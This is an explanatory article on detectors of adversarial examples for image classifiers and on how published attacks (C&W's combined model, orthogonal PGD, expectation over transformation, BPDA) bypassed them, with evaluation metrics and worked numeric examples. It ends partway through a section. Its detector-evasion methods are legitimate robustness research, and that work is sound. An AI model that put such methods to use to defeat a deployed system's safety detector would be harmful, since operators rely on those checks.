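# Adversarial example detectors and how they were bypassed

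## Adversarial examples and the idea of rejecting them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. It is usually a photograph whose pixels have changed too little for a person to notice, but enough for an image classifier to label it differently. An adversarial example detector is a program that tries to recognise such inputs and reject them, so that the classifier's answers are used only for the remaining inputs. Researchers began to propose many detectors around 2016 and 2017, mostly for image classifiers, and others soon began looking for ways around them.

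### How a classifier reaches a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, and returns one label from a fixed set. It computes the label with a neural network, which is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are that layer's activations. An inner layer's activations can serve as the coordinates of a point, which gives every image a place in a feature space. Many detectors work in this space rather than on the pixels.

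The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The logits for an image x are written Z₁(x), Z₂(x) and so on. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 1%, and the classifier returns the first class.

Research in this field often uses three image datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, 32 pixels square. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, with 1,000 classes in the version that most experiments use.

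Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the right label. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each weight to lower the loss, and training repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in that direction. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and use gradients to change the input's pixels, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*.

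Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep network give a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, about half of the digits were still classified correctly under random noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, but none were under adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation.

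Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for many small pixel changes to add up to a large change in output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels (the size of an MNIST image), every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by 0.05. If each pixel increases where its weight is positive and decreases where its weight is negative, the score rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. If the pixels change in random directions, their contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.14. This gap widens as the number of pixels grows.

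### Measuring the change

"Slightly" needs a measure, and nearly all the work uses one of three distances between the original image and the altered one:

- **L₀** is the number of pixels that differ.
- **L₂** is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square the change to each pixel, add the squares and take the root.
- **L∞** is the largest change to any single pixel.

The L₀, L₂ and L∞ distances can rank the same perturbations very differently. Changing ten pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 each gives an L₀ of 10, an L₂ of about 0.95 and an L∞ of 0.3. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.034 gives almost the same L₂, but an L₀ of 784 and an L∞ of 0.034. None of the three distances matches human perception exactly. The perturbation budget, ε, is the limit on the chosen distance.

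An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

### The attacks that recur

The **fast gradient sign method** comes from the same 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss:

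x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and x′ is the altered image. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images. The method was designed to be fast, and it is poor at finding small or targeted changes.

Papernot and colleagues designed **JSMA**, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, to keep L₀ small. It calculates how much changing each pixel would raise the target class's score and lower the others, changes the most useful pixels, and repeats until the label flips. On MNIST it reached its target 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the pixels. It usually searches over pairs of pixels, which makes it impractical on images as large as ImageNet's.

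Projected gradient descent, or **PGD**, replaces the single step of the fast gradient sign method with many small ones. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, a conjecture with considerable experimental support.

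The **C&W attack**, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, works the other way round. PGD fixes the budget and looks for the worst error inside it, whereas the C&W attack fixes the error and looks for the smallest change that causes it. (So results against PGD usually appear as a success rate at a given ε, and results against C&W as an average distance.) In its L₂ form, for a target class t, it uses gradient descent to minimise

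‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared distance from the original image. The second compares the target's logit with the highest other logit. If the highest other logit is 6.5 and the target's is 4, ℓ is 2.5, and the search can lower it by closing the gap. With κ = 0, ℓ stops falling once the two logits are equal, and from then on the search only shrinks the change to the image. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack tries several values to find a good one, because the label never changes if c is too small and the image moves further than it needs to if c is too large.

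Using logits matters a good deal because they change much more evenly than probabilities between the original image and an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of a more conventional loss, built on probabilities, and found that it averaged about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. No single value of c can suit both points.

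The parameter κ sets how confidently the model misclassifies the example. With κ = 20, the search continues until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by 20. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that examples made with κ = 0 generally lie close to the boundary between two classes, while high-confidence examples lie further beyond it. A detector that catches examples near the boundary may therefore miss high-confidence ones.

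Carlini and Wagner's attacks were much stronger than the early ones. When they picked target classes at random on MNIST, the fast gradient sign method found an adversarial example in 42% of cases, even when ε was allowed to increase. Their L∞ attack succeeded every time, with smaller changes. Their L₀ attack changed 16 pixels on average, while JSMA needed at least 45. On ImageNet, they could obtain any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel.

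### Transferability

All these attacks need the gradients of some network, but it need not be the network under attack. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools another, even one with a different design or different training images. In their MNIST tests, between 2% and 87% of the examples transferred, depending on the pair of models. Those examples had very small changes, and examples misclassified with higher confidence transfer much more often. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that the share transferring rose steadily with the confidence parameter κ, to nearly 100% at about κ = 20. Keeping a chosen wrong label is harder on larger problems. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a 2020 survey, cites a large-scale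 study in which untargeted examples transferred easily but targeted ones rarely kept their target.

An attacker can train a substitute model, make adversarial examples that fool it, and send them to a system whose workings are secret. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports such attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. It also compares them to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in the input to a web form. The standard remedy for SQL injection is to check inputs before acting on them, and the paper calls for machine learning systems to do the same.

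### From correcting to rejecting

The first defenses tried to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly, which is more ambitious than rejecting them. The best known, defensive distillation, trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, typically 100, and removes the division afterwards. Reported attack success fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that removing the division leaves the logits about a hundred times larger than usual, which pushes the probabilities almost exactly to 0 or 1 and makes the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Existing attacks failed because they needed that gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed. Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which uses the logits, succeeded on every image.

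Adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training set, had a similar early history. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts that later work traced much of the apparent robustness from such training to gradients that had become uninformative, and that other attacks succeeded.

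Carlini and Wagner wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that no defense had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, which was slightly too harsh. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD and kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST under their strongest attacks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) cites a later review in which theirs was the only defense to survive attackers with full access to the model. But its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 46%, while the best ordinary classifiers of the time scored about 95% on unaltered images.

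Rejecting adversarial examples looked easier than classifying them correctly. A detector only has to flag an altered 7 as suspicious, without working out that it was originally a 7. Developers can often add a detector to an existing classifier without retraining it, and an occasional false alarm may do little harm if a person can review the rejected inputs. Carlini and Wagner counted seven papers within about a year that together proposed ten detectors.

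### A score and a threshold

Most of these detectors compute a score s(x) for the input and compare it with a threshold τ. If s(x) is at most τ, the system returns the classifier's label; otherwise, it rejects the input. (Some detectors measure how normal an input looks and reject low scores, which is equivalent to reversing the sign of the score and the threshold.) The designs differ in how they compute the score, which might come from a second neural network, from the input's position in feature space, or from how much the prediction varies when the classifier includes some randomness.

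Suppose a digit classifier has a detector with τ = 0.5, and four images of a handwritten 7 arrive. The scores are invented.

| Input | Classifier's label | Score | What the system returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7 | 7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 7 altered to pass as a 3 | 3 | 0.8 | Rejection |
| Untidy 7, unaltered | 7 | 0.6 | Rejection, a false alarm |
| 7 altered in a different way | 3 | 0.3 | 3, an unnoticed error |

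A threshold of 0.25 would catch the last image, and a threshold of 0.7 would let the untidy 7 through. No threshold does both, because the score ranks an unaltered image as more suspicious than an altered one.

Most detectors assume that adversarial examples differ from natural inputs in some intrinsic way that a score can measure, beyond being misclassified. There were reasons to believe this. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Wiyatno and colleagues similarly explain that attacks push an image off the region where natural images lie. If that is right, a good enough measure of how typical an input is should detect them.

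An experiment can find a difference between adversarial and normal inputs that is not intrinsic to adversarial examples. In a talk on their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner distinguished the artifacts of one attack from the properties of adversarial examples in general. The early attacks do leave artifacts. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by exactly the same amount, and JSMA sets the few pixels it changes to pure black or pure white. A detector could score very well against either attack by learning these artifacts, but examples made with a different method would not have them.

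## How a detector is tested

A detector can learn the artifacts of one attack, so the result of a test depends on which attack the tester runs. It also depends on how much the attacker is assumed to know about the detector. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner adopted three levels of attacker knowledge from earlier work by Biggio and colleagues and used a separate test for each.

### Three levels of attacker knowledge

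A zero-knowledge attacker has access to the classifier but does not know that a detector exists. To imitate this attacker, the tester runs a strong attack on the classifier alone and counts how many of the resulting examples the detector rejects. This is the easiest test to pass, and a detector that fails it will fail the harder ones too.

A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the classifier, the detector and all their parameters. To simulate this attacker, the tester must write and minimise a new loss function that is low only when the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it. Most of the difficulty is in choosing that function. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

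A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data. The tester can simulate this attacker by splitting the training images in half, training one copy of the detector on each half, attacking the first copy with full access, and trying the resulting examples on the second. The attack works if the examples also evade the second copy. When the detector is separate from the classifier, the attacker keeps full access to the classifier, so the test measures only what the detector adds.

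The limited-knowledge test is informative only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. If examples made without knowledge of the detector already get past it, an attacker with limited knowledge can use those. If an attacker who has every parameter cannot get past the detector, one who knows less cannot either. Otherwise, the test shows how much the defender gains by keeping the parameters secret.

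An attacker with full access to a model (a white-box attacker) can use any attack available to one with less access, but a particular white-box attack may still fail where a cruder method works. This can happen when the attack relies on gradients and the detector makes them vanish, as defensive distillation did. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers, therefore includes a test with SimBA, an attack that uses the classifier's outputs but no gradients.

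### Ten detectors from seven papers

The seven papers that Carlini and Wagner examined were the first to propose detectors for adversarial examples. Three of their ten detectors use a second neural network to separate natural images from adversarial ones. Three use principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions along which they vary most. Two apply other statistical tests, one blurs the image, and one adds randomness to the network.

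Seven of the ten detectors had no published code, so Carlini and Wagner reimplemented them. A faulty reimplementation could make a detector look worse than it is, but several of the reimplemented detectors caught nearly all examples from the early attacks.

The study used targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured robustness by the average L₂ distance between an image and the nearest adversarial example that the C&W attack could find. A useful detector should force the attacker to make larger, more visible changes.

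Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than previously believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. One of these, which uses the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of examples from the early attacks. It caught 81% of examples from the C&W attack, while rejecting 28% of ordinary images. Against white-box attacks designed for each detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could evade every detector with changes too small to see.

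They ended with five recommendations for people who propose defenses, and noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them:

- Use the strongest known attacks, with the fast gradient sign method and JSMA as a first check at most.
- Show that an attacker who knows about the detector still fails.
- Report true and false positive rates, since accuracy is not enough.
- Test on more than MNIST, because detectors tested only there tended to be weaker or useless on CIFAR-10.
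- Publish the code.

### True positives, false positives and the ROC curve

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

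Accuracy combines the detection rate and the false positive rate into one number, so very different detectors can have the same accuracy. Suppose a test set has 100 adversarial and 100 ordinary images. A detector that rejects 20 of the adversarial images and none of the ordinary ones is right 120 times out of 200, or 60% of the time. A detector that rejects all the adversarial images and 80 of the ordinary ones is also right 60% of the time. The first catches some attacks without affecting ordinary use, but the second makes the classifier nearly useless because it rejects most ordinary images.

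The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input has a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value below 0.5, which is common after an adaptive attack, means the detector tends to rate adversarial inputs as more normal than ordinary ones.

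But most of that area comes from thresholds that no defender would choose. In a hypothetical example, detector A gives 60% of adversarial images a higher score than any ordinary image, but scores the other 40% no differently from ordinary images. Detector B gives every adversarial image a fairly high score, but the highest-scoring 40% of ordinary images fall in the same range.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
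|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 60% | 2.5% |
| True positive rate at 40% false positives | 76% | 100% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, report a real case much like detector B. They attacked their own detector on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with a C&W-style L₂ attack. The AUC was 71.5%, but at 1% false positives the detector caught only 1.6% of the adversarial images. At 5% false positives it caught 2.4%, fewer than rejecting 5% of images at random would catch.

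Carlini and Wagner asked defenders to report at least the true positive rate at 1% false positives. Low false positive rates matter because most inputs to a working system are likely to be ordinary. Fixing the rate also lets defenders choose a threshold from ordinary images alone, without guessing which attack will come. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold this way for models that process both images and text, with a target false positive rate of 2%.

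### Attack success at a fixed false positive rate

Researchers who attack detectors often report the attacker's success rate instead. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) defines SR@N as the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's false positive rate is N%. An attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns the wrong label the attacker chose and the detector accepts the image. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images received the target label and the detector caught none of them, or that all the images received it and the detector caught 6%.

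SR@5 is an attack's success rate when the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs, a rate that was chosen because many earlier papers had used it. SR@50 is an extreme case, in which the defender throws away half of all ordinary inputs. Against one ImageNet detector, the attack had an SR@5 of 98.8% and an SR@50 of 54%, so even rejecting half of ordinary inputs would have stopped fewer than half of the attacks.

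Attack success rates can be computed over different sets of images, so it is important to check which set is used. *A Few Large Shifts* separates misclassification, evasion among the misclassified images, and joint success, which is the share of all images that are both misclassified and accepted by the detector. Suppose an attack causes 80 of 100 images to be misclassified and the detector accepts 40 of those 80. Evasion is 50% and joint success is 40%. An attack that concentrates too much on the detector might cause only 10 misclassifications but have all 10 images accepted, giving 100% evasion and 10% joint success.

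### Robust accuracy with detection

None of these figures covers the whole system, because a detector can work well beside a classifier that makes many mistakes on ordinary images. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a measure that includes both. Let f(x) be the system's output for an input x with correct label y, and let ⊥ stand for rejection. The robust risk with detection at budget ε is

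R(ε) = E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

Here d is the chosen distance, 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over inputs. Robust accuracy with detection is 1 − R(ε). An input counts as a success only if the system labels the clean version correctly and, for every allowed change, either labels the altered version correctly or rejects it. The condition on clean inputs prevents a system from scoring well by rejecting everything.

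Few papers report R(ε) directly, but Tramèr derives a bound on it from more common figures. An input can fail in only three ways: the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector rejects the clean version, or some altered version gets a wrong label and the detector accepts it. The share of inputs that fail in at least one way cannot exceed the sum of the separate shares. This gives

R(ε) ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error

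where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector accepts.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 clean test images, its detector wrongly rejects 40, and an attack alters 150 so that the classifier mislabels them and the detector accepts them. At most 240 images fail, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 76%. If 20 of the 40 wrongly rejected images are also among the 50 mislabeled ones, and there is no other overlap, 220 images fail and robust accuracy is 78%.

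The rates must all be measured at the same threshold. An AUC does not give the rates at any one threshold, so Tramèr could not derive a useful bound from papers that reported only an AUC. The false negative rate must also be measured against the worst possible attack. If it is measured against a fixed set of attacks, as in many of the papers he surveyed, the resulting bound reflects only what the paper claims, and a better attack can lower it.

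### What rejection costs

This measure gives no penalty for rejecting an altered input, however small the alteration. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that such rejections can be a serious burden in practice. For example, if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to step in.

Their main example is CCAT, a method that trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on adversarial inputs and rejects any input with low confidence. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%. But changing each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five of the 255 steps between black and white, could make it reject 99.30% of the test images.

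Chen and colleagues propose penalizing rejections according to the size of the change to the input. In the simplest version, rejecting a change of up to a fraction α of the budget counts as an error, and rejecting a larger one does not. Setting α to 0 gives robust accuracy with detection, while setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy, with no credit for rejections. They recommend plotting the result for every α between these values.

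CCAT's score falls from 75.5% to 0.6% with α = 0.05, which on this test means changes of up to 0.02. The paper's own method, which rejects an input if a short PGD search around it finds a different label, stays at about 90%. Systems that behave very differently can therefore all get respectable scores for robust accuracy with detection.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A rejection doesn't help someone who needs the system to accept a wrong label, but it may be enough for someone who wants to stop the car. The 99.30% figure is also for worst-case changes that an attacker has to search for, and random camera noise would probably cause far fewer rejections.

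### When an adaptive attack is too weak

All these measures can be misleading if the attack used in the test is weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, including several detectors. Almost all thirteen papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues bypassed every defense using only known techniques. The designers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

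Many of the original tests reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. Others ran too few steps, or used gradients where a gradient-free method would have worked better. A deeper problem was a loss function that did not track whether the attack succeeded. For example, a loss might keep rewarding confidence in the wrong label after the label has changed, even though the extra confidence triggers the detector. Even a perfect search could then end at an image that the detector rejects.

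Tramèr and colleagues generally succeeded with simpler attacks than the original papers had used, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing. They had picked the defenses for variety and did not drop any after seeing the results, so their results are strong evidence that testing was inadequate at the time. They are weaker evidence against the underlying ideas, some of which Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged might still help in another form.

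### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still often use AUC as their main measure. *GraphRectify* (2026), by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, does this, but also reports accuracy at a fixed threshold and tests against four adaptive attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports AUC for five families of standard attacks on a classifier, which amount to zero-knowledge tests of the detector. It also includes a test in which the attacker takes the detector into account.

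Papers also commonly report averages over several attacks, which can overstate a detector's reliability because an attacker can choose the attack it detects worst. *AEGIS* (2026) reports an average AUC of 91.8% over five types of attack, with its best result, 96.1%, against the old fast gradient sign method. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), AUC ranges from 0.98 against PGD to 0.88 against the fast gradient sign method, so the older and simpler attack was harder to detect.

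Other papers come closer to what Carlini and Wagner asked for. *NeuroTrace* (2026) includes the true positive rate at 1% false positives and explains that security applications need few false alarms. *USAD* (2026) presents a detector that judges a set of images together, and tests it with a PGD attack that has full access to both the classifier and the detector.

Researchers who attack their own detectors tend to report much lower figures. In *A Few Large Shifts*, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of 21% to 23% at 5% false positives under a white-box joint attack. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector accepted 57% of successful PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 96% of those from an L₂ attack with a budget of 3.0. That L₂ budget was generous, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L₂ distance of only about 1.7. They had trained the detector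 only on L∞ examples, and testing it only on L∞ attacks would have missed its weakness to the L₂ attack.

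## How one attack fools a classifier and its detector together

A joint attack has to find an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts, without exceeding the perturbation budget. It uses gradients, as an attack on a classifier alone does, but the extra condition makes the search much easier to get wrong. Many designers who ran joint attacks on their own detectors had little success, and Bryniarski and colleagues attribute this partly to how those attacks combined the two conditions.

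### Two conditions and one budget

Let L(x′) be the classifier's loss for the label t that the attacker wants, so that L is low when the classifier favours t. Let g(x′) be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that the detector accepts x′ when g is negative. The attacker needs an image x′ with

f(x′) = t, g(x′) < 0 and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

The budget is easy to enforce because the attacker can clip any pixel that has moved too far, as PGD does. The other two conditions depend on the pixels through a neural network or another nonlinear calculation, and no simple rule gives the nearest image that meets either one.

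For a classifier alone, PGD avoids this difficulty by minimising L with the budget as the only constraint, which it enforces by clipping pixels. With a detector present, the attacker can minimise either L or g, but the condition on the other remains as a constraint, and clipping pixels can't enforce it.

### The weighted sum

The usual solution is to add the two quantities and minimise

L(x′) + λ g(x′)

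within the budget, where λ is a positive number that sets how much weight the detector gets. The difficulty is in choosing λ. The table gives invented values for three altered versions of one image, all within the budget.

| Altered image | L | g | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: target label, rejected | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B: target label, accepted | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
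| C: original label, accepted | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Only B is a successful attack. A has the lowest sum when λ = 0.5, but the detector rejects it, and when λ = 2 the lowest is C, which still has its original label. B has the lowest sum only when λ is between about 0.83 and 1.26. If C's detector score were −4 instead of −2, no λ would give B the lowest sum, so even a perfect search for the lowest sum would miss it.

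Bryniarski and colleagues call what happens in C "perturbation waste". The attack uses so much of its budget pushing the detector's score needlessly far below the threshold that too little is left to change the label. An attack can also waste its budget by making the classifier very confident in the wrong label while the detector still rejects the image.

The useful range of λ can be narrow. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) searched for λ by hand, found that 5 was too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8. An attacker can't know this range in advance. The best λ may also change during the search, because the detector typically accepts the original image and starts flagging the altered versions only later. In the worst case, no single value works throughout the search. An attacker can avoid this by splitting the search into two phases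 with separate constants, as Carlini and Wagner did against a detector based on kernel density.

A failed weighted-sum attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust, unless the tester has tried many values of λ.

### Carlini and Wagner's combined function

In their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner avoided λ by treating rejection as one more class. For a classifier with N classes and logits Z_F, and a detector whose logit Z_D is positive when it rejects the image, they defined

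G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ᵢ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for i = N + 1

Suppose a classifier has two classes and logits (4, 1). If Z_D = 0.5, the third entry is 1.5 × 4 = 6, so G = (4, 1, 6) and the highest entry is the third, which stands for rejection. If Z_D = −0.5, the third entry is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so G = (4, 1, 2) and the highest entry is class 1. The highest entry of G matches the whole system's decision whenever the top logit is positive. With logits of (−1, −4) and Z_D = 0.5, the third entry would be −1.5, and G would indicate class 1 although the detector rejects the image. Adding a large enough constant to all the classifier's logits fixes this without changing its probabilities.

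The attacker can now run the C&W attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier. The attack compares the target's entry with the highest other entry, which may belong to another class or to the rejection class, and tries to make the target's entry larger. Suppose the target is class 2 and the search has reached classifier logits of (2, 4) with Z_D = 0.5. Then G = (2, 4, 6), and only the rejection class still has a higher entry than the target. The attack continues until Z_D falls below zero, when the classifier outputs the target class and the detector accepts the input.

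Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear in the logits, which makes it possible to find a good value for the C&W attack's constant c. The attack succeeded on every image against the separate detector network for which they designed G. But a detector that measures how much the prediction varies when the network includes some randomness still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. It computes the variation from probabilities instead of logits, which again made it hard to find a good value for c.

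Designers have also used the combined model G to test their own detectors. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) applied it to a detector paired with a classifier protected by a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Fewer than 7% of the C&W examples fooled both. But the joint attack also became worse at fooling the undefended classifier, and the paper suggests that the combined model probably gave a weaker gradient. If so, some of the apparent robustness came from a weaker attack.

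### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues dropped the sum. Their first method, selective gradient descent, checks the classifier's label before each step. If the label is not t, the step lowers L; otherwise, it lowers g. The attack never uses steps on a condition that already holds, and it needs no λ. The relative size of the two gradients also no longer matters, whereas in a sum the larger gradient can outweigh the smaller one.

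This method's weakness is that one step can undo another. Let a be the gradient of L and b the gradient of g. For an image with two pixels, suppose a = (3, 1) and b = (−2, 1). A step of 0.1 against a changes the pixels by (−0.3, −0.1). For small steps, L and g each change by the sum of each pixel's change times that pixel's gradient. L therefore falls by 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0, but g rises by 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, which moves the image closer to being flagged by the detector.

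Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of a that affects the detector. It replaces a with

a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b

Here a·b = 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5 and ‖b‖² = 4 + 1 = 5, so the result is (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). This direction is at right angles to b, since 1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 0. A step of 0.1 against it changes the pixels by (−0.1, −0.2). L falls by 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, and g changes by 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. The detector's score stays the same to first order, and any change comes from the curvature of g and becomes negligible as the steps get smaller.

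Once the classifier returns t, the two gradients swap roles, and the attack lowers g in a direction that leaves L unchanged. (The formula printed in the paper has the projection the wrong way round, and would only change the length of a. The paper's text describes the version given here.)

In the two-pixel example, selective descent can reach the same point in two steps. After the step against a, a step of 0.1 against b lowers g by 0.5 and raises L by 0.5. L has then fallen by 0.5 overall, and g is back where it started. Carlini, who used an early version of the orthogonal attack in 2020, similarly argued that the two methods are equivalent given enough steps, but that the orthogonal one works better when steps are limited. In his attack on the trapdoor defense, the weighted sum had reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46, and alternating steps with the orthogonal correction reduced it to 0.02.

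Orthogonal steps can also be too restrictive. If a and b point in exactly opposite directions, the correction leaves nothing of a and the attack cannot move, whereas selective descent would still take a step.

### Randomness and missing gradients

All these methods need a usable gradient from the detector. A detector that makes random choices, for example by adding noise to the image, gives a different gradient each time. An attacker who follows one of them may end up with an image that fools the detector only for that particular noise. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws:

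∇ₓ E[g_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · (∇ₓ g_r₁(x) + … + ∇ₓ g_rₙ(x))

Here r₁ to rₙ are separate draws of the detector's randomness. The attacker does not need to predict which draw the defender will use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes the attacker knows only the distribution of the draws.

Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea against the randomised detector on which G failed. They sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network, added up their losses, and looked for an image that every version would label as t. This succeeded 98% of the time.

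Averaging over a detector's randomness is not enough if the attack uses the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues describe a detector based on random noise. Its designers had attacked it using expectation over transformation with the usual PGD loss, with little success. The attack worked once Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss to one that pushes the input's logits to match those of an ordinary image from another class.

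Other detectors include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. If a detector rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1, then 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, and the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the detector normally but replace that step with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. For rounding, the replacement can be the pixel's own value, so the attacker calculates as if raising the pixel by 0.01 would raise the rounded value by 0.01. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this technique as the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

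A gradient can also exist but be useless because it changes abruptly from one point to the next. Tramèr and colleagues encountered this problem in a classifier that its designers had deliberately made discontinuous. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack from the 50% its designers had reported to 0.16%.

### Attacks on three published detectors

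Bryniarski and colleagues tested their two methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. Against one of these, the trapdoor defense, both methods succeeded more than 99% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. The other three detectors used quite different signals.

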